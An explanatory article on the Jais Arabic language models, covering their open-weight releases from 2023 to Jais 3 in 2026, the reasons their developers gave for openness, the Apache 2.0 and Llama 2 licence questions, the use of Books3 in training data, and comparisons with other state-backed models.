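# Inception's open-weight releases of the Jais Arabic language models

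## The first Jais release in August 2023 and the reasons given for openness

Jais is a family of large language models for Arabic and English, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In 2023 most such models worked far better in English than in Arabic. On 30 August 2023 the Abu Dhabi company Inception put the first two Jais models online for anyone to download, run and modify. It has since released more Jais models, with a university and an American chip company as its main partners.

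Inception belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that sells AI and cloud computing. G42 had become the mainstay of the Abu Dhabi government's digital work, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 merges Injazat with G42 Cloud and Inception* (2023). Inception's partners on Jais were the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate research university in Abu Dhabi, and Cerebras Systems, a Silicon Valley company whose dinner-plate-sized chips compete with Nvidia's. In 2023 Cerebras announced that it had sold three supercomputers to G42, according to Reuters' *UAE's G42 launches open source Arabic language AI model* (2023). The partners trained Jais on Condor Galaxy 1, a Cerebras supercomputer.

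Andrew Jackson became Inception's chief executive in April 2023. That October, G42 merged Inception with its cloud business and its IT services unit, Injazat, to form a new company, Core42. Cabral (2023) reported the launch in *Gitex*. Jackson became Core42's chief AI officer. In August 2024 G42 made Inception a separate company again, with Jackson back in charge, as Middle East AI News reported in *G42 relaunches Inception with family of 20 open-source Jais AI models*. It now trades as Inception42. The first Jais model has therefore sat under four account names on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models: inception-mbzuai, core42, inceptionai and inception42.

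### Open weights and full openness

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training. The first Jais models had 13 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change its behaviour through further training, without asking the developer. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and users send their questions to the developer's servers.

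An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and method, so outsiders can check how the developer made it and, with enough computing power, reproduce it. The *Jais* entry in the OSAI Index, a European index of openness, has fourteen criteria and lists weights separately from data, code and documentation.

The Jais partners have not always kept to this distinction. MBZUAI's *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model* (2023) used the term "open-source". MBZUAI (2025) used the more exact "open-weight" when it announced Jais 2. The university has since applied the stronger label to a different family of models, K2 Horizon, which Combs covered in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (September 2026).

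A base model only continues the text it receives, while a chat model has also been trained to follow instructions.

- 30 August 2023: Jais 13B, as a base model and a chat model.
- 9 November 2023: Jais 30B, which G42 announced under the Core42 name.
- August 2024: a family of 20 models, from 590 million to 70 billion parameters.
- 9 December 2025: Jais 2, whose versions have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.
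- 15 October 2026: Jais 3, a joint launch by MBZUAI and Inception42 according to Aletihad's report of that day (2026).

Inception built some of its 2024 models, Jais 70B and several smaller ones, by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic. For Jais 2, the partners returned to training from scratch at both sizes.

### The 13-billion-parameter models

The main obstacle was a shortage of Arabic text. Arabic has more than 400 million speakers but accounts for only 0.9 per cent of the content on the web, against 58.8 per cent for English, according to Computer Weekly's *The world's most advanced Arabic LLM is now available on open source*. In *Jais and Jais-chat*, the paper that accompanied the release, Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) reported that they gathered about 55 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Arabic web pages, news, books and Wikipedia. Machine translation of English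 text into Arabic brought the total to 72 billion. They trained on this Arabic text 1.6 times over, for an effective 116 billion tokens, and added 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code, bringing the training total to 395 billion.

Arabic made up a little under a third of the training. The team hoped that skills learnt from English and code would carry over into Arabic, and it chose the proportions by testing different mixtures on smaller models. Timothy Baldwin, a professor at MBZUAI, told Reuters that code helped with reasoning "because it spells out the (logical) steps".

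The team also built its own tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokeniser designed around English splits Arabic words into small fragments. Sahu and colleagues measured an average of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word for the tokeniser in OpenAI's older GPT-2, and 1.05 for the Jais tokeniser. With fewer tokens per word, the model needs less computation for the same passage and can process more text at once.

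The team released two models for download, a base model and a chat model. It made the chat model by further training the base model on more than 3.6 million Arabic and 6 million English instruction-response pairs, including examples of refusing harmful requests. Both models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The team's chat website had additional filters that neither download included.

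Sahu and colleagues compared Jais with other models on twelve Arabic tests covering knowledge, common-sense reasoning, and misinformation and bias. They gave the models no worked examples. For each question, the software added each candidate answer to the question and chose the combination with the highest probability under the model.

| Model | Parameters | Average on the Arabic tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
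| Random guessing | – | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 38.1 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 40.1 |
| BLOOMz (BLOOM tuned to follow instructions) | 7.1 billion | 42.9 |
| Jais, smaller version | 6.7 billion | 43.2 |
| Jais | 13 billion | 46.5 |
| Jais-chat | 13 billion | 48.4 |

Inception's *Jais-13b* page on Hugging Face lists an average score of 40.9, rather than 40.1, for BLOOM, an open model that covers dozens of languages. The lower number agrees with the twelve individual scores in the paper. The page's table omits one of the twelve tests, which may explain the difference.

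Jais's average of 46.5 was a modest improvement on the 33.6 expected from guessing, but Llama 2, at the same size, scored barely above guessing. Jais led BLOOM by 6.4 points, partly because it was larger. Between the two base models of about 7 billion parameters, the lead was 3.1 points. It is also somewhat unclear what the tests measured, since most were translated from English, nearly all of them with the Jais team's own translation system. The gap was clearest on university-level questions about Arabic literature, where Jais scored 58.3, BLOOM 37.1 and Llama 2 32.0, though the Jais team had compiled that test and it had only 175 questions.

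Even with these caveats, the release filled a gap. Sahu and colleagues knew of no earlier public model made specifically for Arabic with more than a billion parameters. Another group had described JASMINE, a set of Arabic models with up to 13 billion parameters, but had not released them. In mid-2023, anyone who wanted to study a large model that handled Arabic had to use a multilingual one trained on only a small share of Arabic text, or a closed one that ran on its developer's servers. The closed models were better. When the team had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 open-ended questions in Arabic, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each scored about 400 points higher than Jais-chat, on a scale that ran to 4,000. But Jais was a fairly capable Arabic model whose weights people could examine directly.

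### The reasons the developers gave

Sahu and colleagues gave the first reason on record, writing that they were releasing the two models "with the aim of promoting research on Arabic LLMs". This is an argument for open weights in particular, because researchers need the weights to retrain a model or examine its inner workings.

The paper's conclusion gives another reason, less related to universities, which is that the models would offer local organisations "sovereign and private deployment options". Sovereign AI is AI that a state builds or controls so as not to depend on foreign suppliers. A ministry that has downloaded the weights can run the model on its own machines, keep its documents in-house and keep using the model if a supplier cuts off service. It could do none of this if it only had access to a model on someone else's server. G42 could have supplied ministries in the United Arab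 Emirates under private contracts, so public release matters for sovereignty mainly because it gives the same option to organisations in Cairo or Rabat that have no contract with G42.

In its announcement of 30 August 2023, MBZUAI repeated the research aim and added that the release could "serve as a model for other languages currently underrepresented in mainstream AI". A developer working on one of those languages, such as Swahili, gains almost nothing from weights trained on Arabic and English. The paper's method for combining a language that has little training data with one that has plenty is more useful. MBZUAI also wrote of Abu Dhabi's "leading position as a hub for AI", but it tied that claim to the model as a whole and did not explain why a hub should release its weights.

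Jackson, as Inception's chief executive, spoke in the same announcement of a "dedication to democratizing AI". A year later, when the company published the 20-model family, he said that Jais existed "to preserve Arabic heritage, culture and language, and to democratise access to AI" (The National, *UAE-developed LLM Jais 70B aims to democratise access to AI*, August 2024). Heritage is a reason to build an Arabic model, but a closed model might serve it just as well. Access is a better reason for openness, because open weights widen access for people who build things. For somebody who only wants to ask questions in Arabic, an app such as Jais Chat, which Core42 released free for iPhone in May 2024, is far more useful than a file of weights.

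Regional leadership later became an explicit theme. Preslav Nakov, who heads MBZUAI's department of natural language processing, told Khaleej Times in *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* (2025) that sovereign Arabic models allow "the Arab world to lead rather than follow". Separately, he said that publishing the weights lets researchers, startups and governments build on a strong foundation. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes accessibility and openness as "central" to the team's philosophy and again names research collaboration as an aim.

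Natalia Vassilieva of Cerebras looked back on the project at a webinar in June 2026, reported in *UAE's Jais Arabic large language models teaching AI to understand cultural context* (Ghaith, 2026). She described models that process Arabic inefficiently and know little of Arab culture, and said, "We wanted all of that to get fixed." Her comments explain why the partners built Jais, but not why they published it, and the same is true of many of the statements above.

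Inception and Microsoft also described commercial plans, though nobody gave these as a reason for openness. Jackson told Computer Weekly in 2023 that Inception wanted to adapt its model to proprietary data for companies in different industries. In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) said it would offer G42 products, including Jais, through its Azure cloud service. Inception may have released the model for free to attract customers for paid adaptation and hosting, a common practice in software, but this is a guess based on how well it fits these facts.

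### What observers inferred

Journalists put more weight on national standing than the developers did. Computer Weekly called the first release a step forward in Abu Dhabi's ambition to become a leading hub for AI. Khaleej Times wrote that Jais 2 strengthened the country's position in Arabic AI. Middle East AI News addressed openness most directly, describing the 2024 release as a sign of G42's commitment to open source and as strengthening Abu Dhabi's "open-source ecosystem".

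Prestige is a plausible motive. The developers came close to admitting it when they spoke of a hub, and a model that foreigners can download and test improves a reputation more than one they have to take on trust. But reporters inferred such motives from the release, and none offered evidence of how G42 or the government made the decision.

The idea that Jais served to advertise Cerebras hardware is further from the partners' stated purposes and rests on what Cerebras stood to gain. The company was selling an alternative to Nvidia's chips when those were scarce, and G42 was a customer for three of its supercomputers. In MBZUAI's announcement, Cerebras head Andrew Feldman called Jais "a testament to how incredibly easy CG-1 is to use", referring to the Condor Galaxy machine. Three years later, the Jais Team mentioned in the opening summary of its report that the Jais 2 chat app ran at up to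 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. The partners therefore did use Jais to promote the machines, but this does not show that promotion influenced the decision to publish the weights, because a closed model trained on Condor Galaxy could have been promoted in the same way. Open weights would only have added a way for sceptical buyers to check the quality of the result.

### Whether researchers took it up

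If the models were released for research, researchers should have used them. Computer Weekly reported thousands of downloads within a day of release, but later counts were erratic. Hugging Face shows the number of downloads over the previous month. On 25 May 2026, Inception's *Jais Former Releases* list showed 852 for the 13-billion-parameter base model, about 8,150 for the chat model, and between 12 and 207 for each of the four versions of Jais 30B. The base model's page showed 3,099 on 27 July and 264 on 19 August, and the *Jais-13b-chat* page showed 310 on 18 August. The account changed its name from inceptionai to inception42 between the July and August readings, which may have affected the figures. Inception42's newer *Jais 2 8B Chat* had 13,406.

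A download count that falls by nine-tenths in under four weeks is a poor measure of steady use. It counts file requests rather than users. An automated test that fetches the model every night raises the count, while a ministry that downloaded the weights once in 2023 and has used them daily since adds nothing in 2026. The count also excludes copies hosted elsewhere, such as the copy of Core42's *jais 30b v3* under a different Hugging Face account. Most importantly, it doesn't distinguish a doctoral student's downloads from those for a shop's customer-service bot.

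The first users MBZUAI named in 2023 were mostly ministries and large companies: the foreign and industry ministries, Abu Dhabi's health department, the state oil company ADNOC, Etihad Airways, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the telecoms group e&. That supports the argument about sovereign deployment better than the one about research. MBZUAI also listed universities, among them Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh and New York University Abu Dhabi, but as partners with early access for testing. The National mentions Jais Climate, a derived model from 2023 for climate research. It came from Core42 and MBZUAI, so it is little evidence of uptake by outsiders.

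A team from MBZUAI, the university that had co-developed Jais, got its best results from other models in AMIYA, a 2026 shared task on making models write in Arabic dialects. *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026* (Gaber, Allam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained a range of downloadable models on the organisers' data for five dialects. The best results came from ALLaM, a Saudi model, for Egyptian; from Llama for Moroccan and Palestinian; and from Aya, by the Canadian company Cohere, for Saudi and Syrian. This is some evidence against Jais, since the team had as much reason as any to favour it, but one contest with fixed training data does not rank models in general.

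Researchers may have looked elsewhere by then because the 2024 Jais models scored lower than similar-sized rivals on AraGen, a test that grades written answers in Arabic for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. In the developers' own figures, published by Inception42, two Jais chat models of about 7 billion parameters from that family scored 41.0 and 39.4, while ALLaM and the Qatari model Fanar, at similar sizes, both scored 53.2. Jais 2, with 8 billion parameters, scored 58.6, but it had been out for only three months when the AMIYA papers appeared in March 2026.

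Other signs of research use would not show up in downloads or contests. Inception told The National that the 2024 family drew partly on feedback from developers in Arabic language processing, and that this was why it included a model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Ghaith, Nakov said at the 2026 webinar that other groups now use the team's Arabic tests as reference points. Those tests are probably a lasting contribution to the field, though the team could have published them without releasing any weights.

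## What the licence allows and what was held back, from Jais 13B to Jais 2

Inception released the first Jais models under the Apache 2.0 licence and kept that licence through Jais 2. The licence dates from January 2004 and was written for software, but most of it applies to model weights without difficulty.

### Apache 2.0 applied to weights

The licence lets anyone who receives the work copy, modify and share it worldwide, free of charge, according to *Apache License 2.0* in SPDX's catalogue of software licences. This permission is irrevocable, so it would remain in force even if Inception deleted Jais from Hugging Face.

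The duties fall only on people who pass the model on. They must:

- include a copy of the licence;
- mark any files they have changed;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices;
- pass on the credits in the developer's NOTICE file, if there is one.

A company that runs Jais on its own servers and sells only the answers isn't passing the model on, so it has none of these duties. A company that trains Jais further may keep the new weights secret or sell them under its own terms.

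Apache 2.0 also covers patents. Each contributor gives users permission to use any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone over a claim that the model infringes the user's patent loses this permission on the day of filing but keeps the copyright permission. The clause probably matters less for weights than for code, since a patent is more likely to cover a way of training or running a model than a list of numbers.

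Finally, the developer offers the model "as is", with no promise that it works or that the developer had the right to release it.

Apache 2.0 defines a work's source as the "preferred form for making modifications", which for a program means its code. The definition is ambiguous for a model because the preferred form depends on the change. Someone who wants to teach Jais another dialect would start from the weights, but someone who wants to remove a set of books from its training would need the data. Inception doesn't have to resolve this ambiguity, because the licence never requires a publisher to release the source. A developer can release a model under Apache 2.0 and keep all of the training data private.

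It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer, not a person, produces them. If it doesn't, people need no permission to copy the Jais weights, and Inception would struggle to enforce the licence's requirement to keep notices.

### The "prohibited" uses

On the page for Jais 13B, Inception wrote that it was releasing the model under a "full open source license". It also wrote that "it is prohibited" to use the model in ways that break the law, and listed things people "should not" use it for, including hate speech, misinformation, handling personal or confidential information, and medical, legal or financial decisions without human oversight. The list is hard to follow literally, because Inception suggests on the same page that the model be used for customer service, where an assistant can hardly avoid personal information.

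The web page's list of uses to avoid probably doesn't bind anyone. Apache 2.0 doesn't limit use, and it defines its terms as its own nine sections, which don't include a paragraph on a web page. The list's wording, "should not", also reads as advice. The ban on illegal use adds little because the law already forbids it.

The best argument that the page's list of prohibited uses is binding is that a contract can exist alongside a licence. The words "By using Jais, you acknowledge and accept" do sound like a contract, but in that sentence the user accepts only that the model may produce false or offensive text, not the limits on use. A programmer can also download the weights with a script without seeing the page. For Jais 2, the developers called similar uses "inappropriate" instead of "prohibited", which is closer to the list's legal force.

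Inception's separate terms of use for Jais are more restrictive than Apache 2.0. They took effect on 6 August 2024, a day after the company announced its 20-model family. Inception described them as a licence based "in part" on Apache 2.0, but they override Apache 2.0 wherever the two conflict. They forbid using Jais's output to build competing models or to make important decisions about people in areas such as housing and employment. English law applies, and disputes go to the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone.

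These terms most likely apply only to Inception's chat service, though Inception doesn't say so explicitly. If they also covered the downloads, Jais would not be open in the usual sense. Many of the clauses only make sense for a service that Inception runs itself. For instance, Inception may suspend access and may use what people type to improve the service, and it can do neither with a model on somebody else's computer. The family's model card lists Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the terms. However, the terms do mention services that people reach through "the Jais Hugging Face page". One clause also forbids modifying or copying Jais, but it is in square brackets, as if left over from a draft.

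### The 2024 family and Llama 2

Inception's *Jais Family Model Card* (2024) divides the 20 models into two groups. The fourteen "jais-family" models, which Inception and Cerebras trained from scratch, have between 590 million and 30 billion parameters. The six "jais-adapted" models started from Meta's Llama 2 and have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Each group is half base models and half chat models. The card lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for all 20.

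To adapt Llama 2, the developers added 32,000 Arabic tokens to its tokeniser, doubling its vocabulary. The model needed a set of numbers to represent each new token, and the developers estimated starting values from those in Jais 30B. They trained only these numbers on about 15 billion tokens of Arabic and English, and then trained the whole model. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 371 billion tokens in total, of which 334 billion were Arabic.

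Jais 70B was the centrepiece of the release, and it has the most doubtful licence of the models. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI models* described the model's size as unprecedented for Arabic in the open-source community.

Meta lets people download Llama 2 for free, but under a licence of its own. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allows modification and commercial use, with several conditions that Apache 2.0 lacks:

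- Anyone who passes on Llama 2, or a model derived from it, must include a copy of Meta's agreement. Copies of Llama 2 must also carry a one-line copyright notice from Meta in a text file.
- Nobody may use Llama 2 or its output to improve another large language model, unless that model also derives from Llama 2.
- Users must follow Meta's use policy, which rules out military work, running critical infrastructure and much else. The agreement incorporates the policy, so it binds users in a way that the list on the Jais 13B page does not.
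- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needs Meta's permission.

Fortune (2023) described the last condition as a move to lock out rivals. The condition depends on user numbers in June 2023, the month before the release, so as worded it does not affect a company that passed 700 million users later.

Inception owns the changes it made and can offer them under any licence it likes. But Meta's licence is "non-transferable" and doesn't include the right to sublicense, so Inception cannot remove Meta's conditions from the underlying model. Those conditions still apply even though training altered the weights heavily, because Meta's terms cover derived models. Inception's *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI Models* (2024) compares Jais 70B with its "base model", Llama 2.

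The model card for Inception's *jais-adapted-7b* contains neither Meta's agreement nor Meta's notice, and its only licence tag is Apache 2.0. A separate file among the downloads could meet Meta's requirements, or Meta may have privately agreed to other terms. Otherwise, Inception has broken the conditions on redistribution, and users who rely on the Apache tag will think they have more freedom than they do.

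### A firm building on each model

Suppose a software firm in Cairo sells phone companies an assistant that answers their customers' questions. The firm first builds it on the chat version of jais-family-30b and later considers moving to jais-adapted-70b. If Meta's terms apply to the second model, the firm's position would be as follows.

| What the firm wants to do | With jais-family-30b | With jais-adapted-70b |
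|---|---|---|
| Run the model itself and sell the answers | No duties | Follow Meta's use policy, and perhaps give customers Meta's agreement |
| Give customers the weights to install | Include the Apache licence, mark changed files and keep notices | Do the same, and include Meta's agreement and notice |
| Train another language model on the answers | Allowed | Allowed only if that model derives from Llama 2 |
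| Sell a version to an army | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Supply the weights to a company that had over 700 million monthly users in June 2023 | Allowed | That company needs Meta's permission |

The first row has "perhaps" because Meta's condition applies to anyone who makes a derived model "available" to others, and selling the model's answers might count. In the last row, the company would not need permission if it received the model as part of a finished product for end users.

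Under Meta's agreement, using any part of Llama 2 counts as acceptance, but it is doubtful whether this binds a firm that saw only an Apache label. If copyright protects weights, the firm needs Meta's permission even if it never accepted the agreement. It could not easily hold Inception responsible either, because Apache 2.0 disclaims any promise about ownership.

Meta can also end its licence if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. Permission to use the larger model may therefore depend on an American company and the courts of California, which is a serious drawback for a government that chose Jais to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The permission for jais-family-30b is irrevocable.

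The firm would give up fairly little by staying with the smaller model. In Inception's own Arabic tests, the adapted 70B chat model averaged 52.9 per cent, and the 30B chat model with the longest context averaged 51.6. The gap was wider on ArabicMMLU, a test of regional knowledge written in Arabic, where they scored 66.8 and 59.9. But the 30B model can process 16,384 tokens at once, compared with 4,096 for the adapted 70B model, which matters for long customer histories.

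### Jais 2 and the contact form

Jais 2 isn't built on Llama 2, so Meta's licence no longer applies. The *Jais 2* report lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for all the models.

In March 2026, users had to log in and agree to share their contact information before they could download the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 model. In August 2026, the page for the 8-billion-parameter chat model, now under the Inception42 name, showed no such requirement. It is unclear whether the requirement for the larger model remains.

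A gate of this kind does little to control who has the model, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone who gets the weights repost them publicly. Inception does get a list of the people who requested the model from it directly, which may be useful for sales or support. But a ministry that would rather not tell G42 what it is running has to find another copy. Meta's gate on Llama 2 does more, because users have to accept a binding agreement as well as share their details.

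Inception also released fewer kinds of model with Jais 2. In 2023 and 2024 it published a base model alongside every chat model, but in March 2026 its *Jais-2-Family* collection contained only two models, both chat models. Middle East AI News named the same two when it covered the launch. Inception42 has since added a compressed version of the smaller chat model.

The team describes training base models for Jais 2 and then putting them through further stages, including three passes over more than 20 million pairs of instructions and responses. Researchers need the base models if they want to study what a model learns from raw text alone or do their own instruction training. In the report's release notes, the team recommends Jais 2 as a foundation for building chat models "like Jais 2 Chat", in wording that closely follows the 2023 paper. People could download the base model in 2023, but the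 Jais 2 base models were not released. The report's phrase "full openness of weights" is therefore too strong, unless it refers only to the finished models.

### Data and code

None of the Jais releases was fully open. The Hugging Face pages include code for running the models, but not the code used to prepare the data and train the models. The developers also did not publish the assembled training data or the instruction pairs used to train the chat models.

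Sahu and colleagues described much of the first model's data, listing sources by name with the number of tokens from each. Many of the sources are public, such as Wikipedia and United Nations transcripts, and an outsider could gather a fair approximation of these. The outsider would still lack ArabicNews 2020, Inception's own collection of articles from Arabic news channels, which had 1.87 billion tokens, or about 3 per cent of the Arabic text excluding translations. Also missing would be the text that Inception machine-translated from English, some 18 billion tokens and about a quarter of all the Arabic. Inception's translation system was a standard design trained on public data, so an outsider could build something similar but would not get the same text.

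Later descriptions of the training data are vaguer. For Jais 30B, G42 mentioned web pages from 2021 to 2023 along with news, books and journals from the Emirates and the region. The Jais 2 team gave the exact proportions of its main training mixture (28 per cent Arabic, 40 per cent web text, 20 per cent mathematics, 10 per cent code and 2 per cent synthetic data) and many of its training settings. But it tested three well-known collections of English web text and identified them only as Corpus 1, Corpus 2 and Corpus 3. The team chose Corpus 3 because it gave the best Arabic results in the largest test models. Readers can learn much about the method from these details, but they can't repeat the training. MBZUAI has since published data and code with its K2 Horizon models.

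The OSAI Index entry, in the version of 9 April 2025, covers the chat version of jais-adapted-70b. It describes the base weights as "based on LLama2" and the chat model's weights as "behind consent form", so Jais 2 was not the first gated Jais release. For licensing, the entry lists "weights under apache 2", but the index's criterion requires approved open-source licences for the whole project, including the data and training code. The entry predates Jais 2 and does not cover the models Inception trained from scratch.

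### Books3

The detailed list from 2023 also shows a legal problem, because one of the English sources was Books3, a collection of pirated books from the private file-sharing site Bibliotik. Sahu and colleagues used 25.1 billion tokens of it in English. They also translated 15 billion tokens of it into Arabic, which made up about a fifth of the model's Arabic text. They went through the Arabic text 1.6 times during training, so roughly an eighth of the whole training run came from Books3 in English or Arabic.

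On the model's page, Inception described the training data as "publicly available". People could download Books3, but the books' authors had not given permission. In most countries copyright also covers translation, so the Arabic versions raise a separate question from whether a developer may train on the books.

Some of this text may also be in later models. The Jais 2 team built its Arabic data on the set it had used for the first Jais, and it does not mention removing the translated books when it describes the changes.

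The Apache licence cannot resolve any of this, because Inception can license only the rights it holds, and it holds none in the books. If a court decided that the weights contained copies of them, or if Jais repeated long passages to a customer, the author would still have a claim despite the licence. The firm in Cairo could be liable for its own copying even though it had no part in choosing the training data. It would have little recourse against Inception, because Apache 2.0 excludes most liability for damages and any promise that the work is free of other people's claims.

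## Siraj, Jais 3 and the choices of other state-backed developers

In July 2026 Inception42 announced Siraj, a closed Arabic model that customers use through an online service. In October it joined MBZUAI in launching Jais 3, an Arabic model whose weights anyone can download.

### Siraj

Inception42 developed Siraj with Microsoft for governments and companies, according to Al Bayan's *«إنسبشن 42» تطلق نموذج «سراج» باللغة العربية* (2026). Siraj is based on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Customers use Siraj through Compass, Core42's AI platform.

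Inception42 almost certainly doesn't have Siraj's weights, so it can't publish them. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4.1 and lets Microsoft run the model on its cloud. Another company can adapt the model in two main ways, and the weights stay on the host's servers in both. It can leave the weights unchanged, write fixed instructions for the model and add a store of documents for its software to search before each answer. Or it can pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on its own examples. The company uploads questions with good answers, the host trains a private version of the model on them, and the company receives a name for its software to use when calling that version.

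Fine-tuning services often store the changes as a small set of extra numbers, separate from the original weights. Even if Microsoft handed these over, nobody could use them without GPT-4.1 itself. By contrast, Inception could release a complete adapted version of Llama 2 in 2024, despite doubts about its licence, because Meta had already published the original weights. Contracts with OpenAI or Microsoft may also forbid publication of Siraj, but Inception42 has no weights to publish anyway.

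It could still publish the parts it made itself, such as its Arabic training examples or the tests it used. Outsiders could then check how much Siraj improves on plain GPT-4.1 in Arabic.

Al Bayan calls Compass a "sovereign" AI platform. For Siraj, the word must refer to where the service runs and who operates it, since the underlying model, GPT-4.1, is American. A ministry may get a promise that its documents will stay in the country, but it can't move Siraj to another host, and it depends on OpenAI and Microsoft to keep the model available.

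### Jais 3

Jais 3 consists of six language models with between 900 million and 375 billion parameters. They are meant to work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps, such as searching the web or turning a set of Arabic documents into a spreadsheet. The technical report, *Jais 3* (2026), lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for all six. The download page belongs to the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), MBZUAI's laboratory for large models, not to Inception42.

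The launch also included a speech model, Jais-ASR. It transcribes standard Arabic and the dialects of 19 Arab countries, and handles speakers who switch into English or French, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026). The Jais team lists Jais-ASR under Apache 2.0 but gives only a GitHub address, and developers mostly use GitHub for code rather than weights. *Sada-ASR* (2026), by a rival speech team, cites a Hugging Face page for the model and appears to group it with systems that users run on their own machines. The weights are probably available, though neither source confirms it.

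The partners published much more of Jais 3 than of earlier versions. Besides the final weights, they released a copy of each model from the end of every training stage, the training code and logs, and the code for most of the tests. The team also names its data sources more fully than the Jais 2 team did, but it released only a sample of the training data. The sources include 11.9 billion tokens containing Arabic books from partners, which the team may not have the right to share. Jais 3 is therefore more open than an open-weight model, but not fully open by the usual definition.

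### What K2 Horizon adds

Each Jais 3 model is a further-trained version of a K2 Horizon model of the same size. IFM released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the release contains:

- the final weights of six models;
- 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training;
- 21.6 terabytes of training data;
- logs from 58 training runs;
- 17 collections of code.

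The models and data carry the Apache 2.0 licence, except for a collection of web text under CC BY 4.0, which requires only that users give credit.

The 21.6 terabytes are the data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. For the later stages, IFM published the programs that made the data rather than the data itself, so that others can generate it again. Because language models write much of that data, running the programs again would produce similar but not identical text. MBZUAI (2026) therefore slightly overstated the release when it announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and method.

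The first benefit of K2 Horizon for Jais is simpler licensing. Unlike the Jais versions built on Llama 2, Jais 3 has the same licence as its base model, so the firm in Cairo could use even the 375-billion-parameter version without having to work out whose terms apply.

The second benefit is that the Jais 3 team could reuse K2 Horizon's training data. A model that trains on a new language tends to lose some of its old skills. Developers can limit the loss by mixing in material the model has already seen, a technique known as replay. Inception couldn't do this properly in 2024 because Meta never published Llama 2's training data. In the main stage of Jais 3's training, each model trained on about 201.5 billion tokens, of which 50.4 billion came from K2 Horizon's later-stage data. The team could also keep K2 Horizon's tokeniser, because IFM, unlike Meta, had designed it with Arabic in mind.

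Outsiders can also now compare the models before and after the Arabic training. By the team's own measurements, that training raised the average Arabic score by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model. On agent tasks, 21 of the 38 scores for models of up to 36 billion parameters rose, 9 stayed about the same and 8 fell. None of the largest model's seven scores rose, and four fell.

One of those four is awkward for an Arabic model because it tests office work in Arabic. The team wrote its 220 tasks, in which a model reads work documents and produces files such as spreadsheets and memos. K2 Horizon's largest model completed 69.1 per cent of them to the required standard, and the Jais 3 version completed 64.1 per cent. The team says this is because its training examples for this kind of work came from MiniMax-M3, a Chinese model that scores only 49.5 per cent, so the largest model was learning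 from a weaker one. A ministry that wants this kind of help may do better with K2 Horizon itself. It can run both models to compare them, but it would have to write its own tasks because the office test is still unpublished.

The Jais team writes that others can repeat its work because "every part of the starting point is public". Nearly all of the starting point is public, but much of the data used in the Arabic training is not, so anyone rebuilding Jais 3 would have to regenerate the replay data and find substitutes for most of the Arabic text. Building another Arabic model on K2 Horizon, or a Swahili one, would be much easier. K2 Horizon therefore does far more than the first Jais weights did for MBZUAI's 2023 aim of helping other neglected languages.

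The published data also helps with the copyright problem, because an author who suspects that K2 Horizon was trained on a pirated book can search the pre-training data for it. Authors can't do this for the Arabic books used to train Jais 3.

### Who now decides on releases

The first Jais models and Jais 2 were released on Inception's Hugging Face account, and MBZUAI put Inception first in its headline when it announced Jais 2 in December 2025. The weights, code and logs for Jais 3 are all on MBZUAI's accounts. Emarat Al Youm reported that the university launched the models through IFM, "in cooperation with" Inception42. Aletihad's headline gave the two organisations equal billing but also named the university first. The team's report credits three people, including MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, with conceiving, designing and leading Jais 3.

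The change started before 2026. *Jais 2* was already an IFM technical report that listed the institute ahead of Inception, although Inception hosted the weights.

These facts show who published Jais 3, but not necessarily who decided to publish it. Inception42 may have had a say, or even a veto, under an agreement with the university. But the university now controls the base model, the download page and most of the public explanation, so it probably has most of the say over releases. Inception42 keeps its own page for Jais 2 and the older models. Apache 2.0 would also let it build a private Arabic model on K2 Horizon.

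The two organisations also have different interests, since a university benefits when others read, copy and cite its work. Inception42 has customers, and the 2026 product it built specifically for governments and companies is closed. If the company had still been in sole charge, it might have released less of Jais 3's data and code, though this is speculation.

### Four other developers

Other state-backed developers have made a range of choices about release.

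| Model | Starting point | Licence | Parts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B (Abu Dhabi, May 2023) | From scratch | Own licence with a royalty, then Apache 2.0 | Weights and part of the web data |
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi, September 2023) | From scratch | Own licence with limits on use and hosting | Weights |
| ALLaM 7B preview (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | Weights of a chat model |
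| humain-m3 (Saudi Arabia, September 2026) | Commissioned from MiniMax | MiniMax Community License, promised | Weights, promised |
| Fanar 1 9B (Qatar, 2025) | Google's Gemma 2 | Apache 2.0, with Google's terms on the base model | Weights |
| Apertus (Switzerland, September 2025) | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | Weights, checkpoints, code and the means to rebuild the data |
| Jais 3 (Abu Dhabi, October 2026) | K2 Horizon | Apache 2.0 | Weights, checkpoints, code, logs and a sample of the data |

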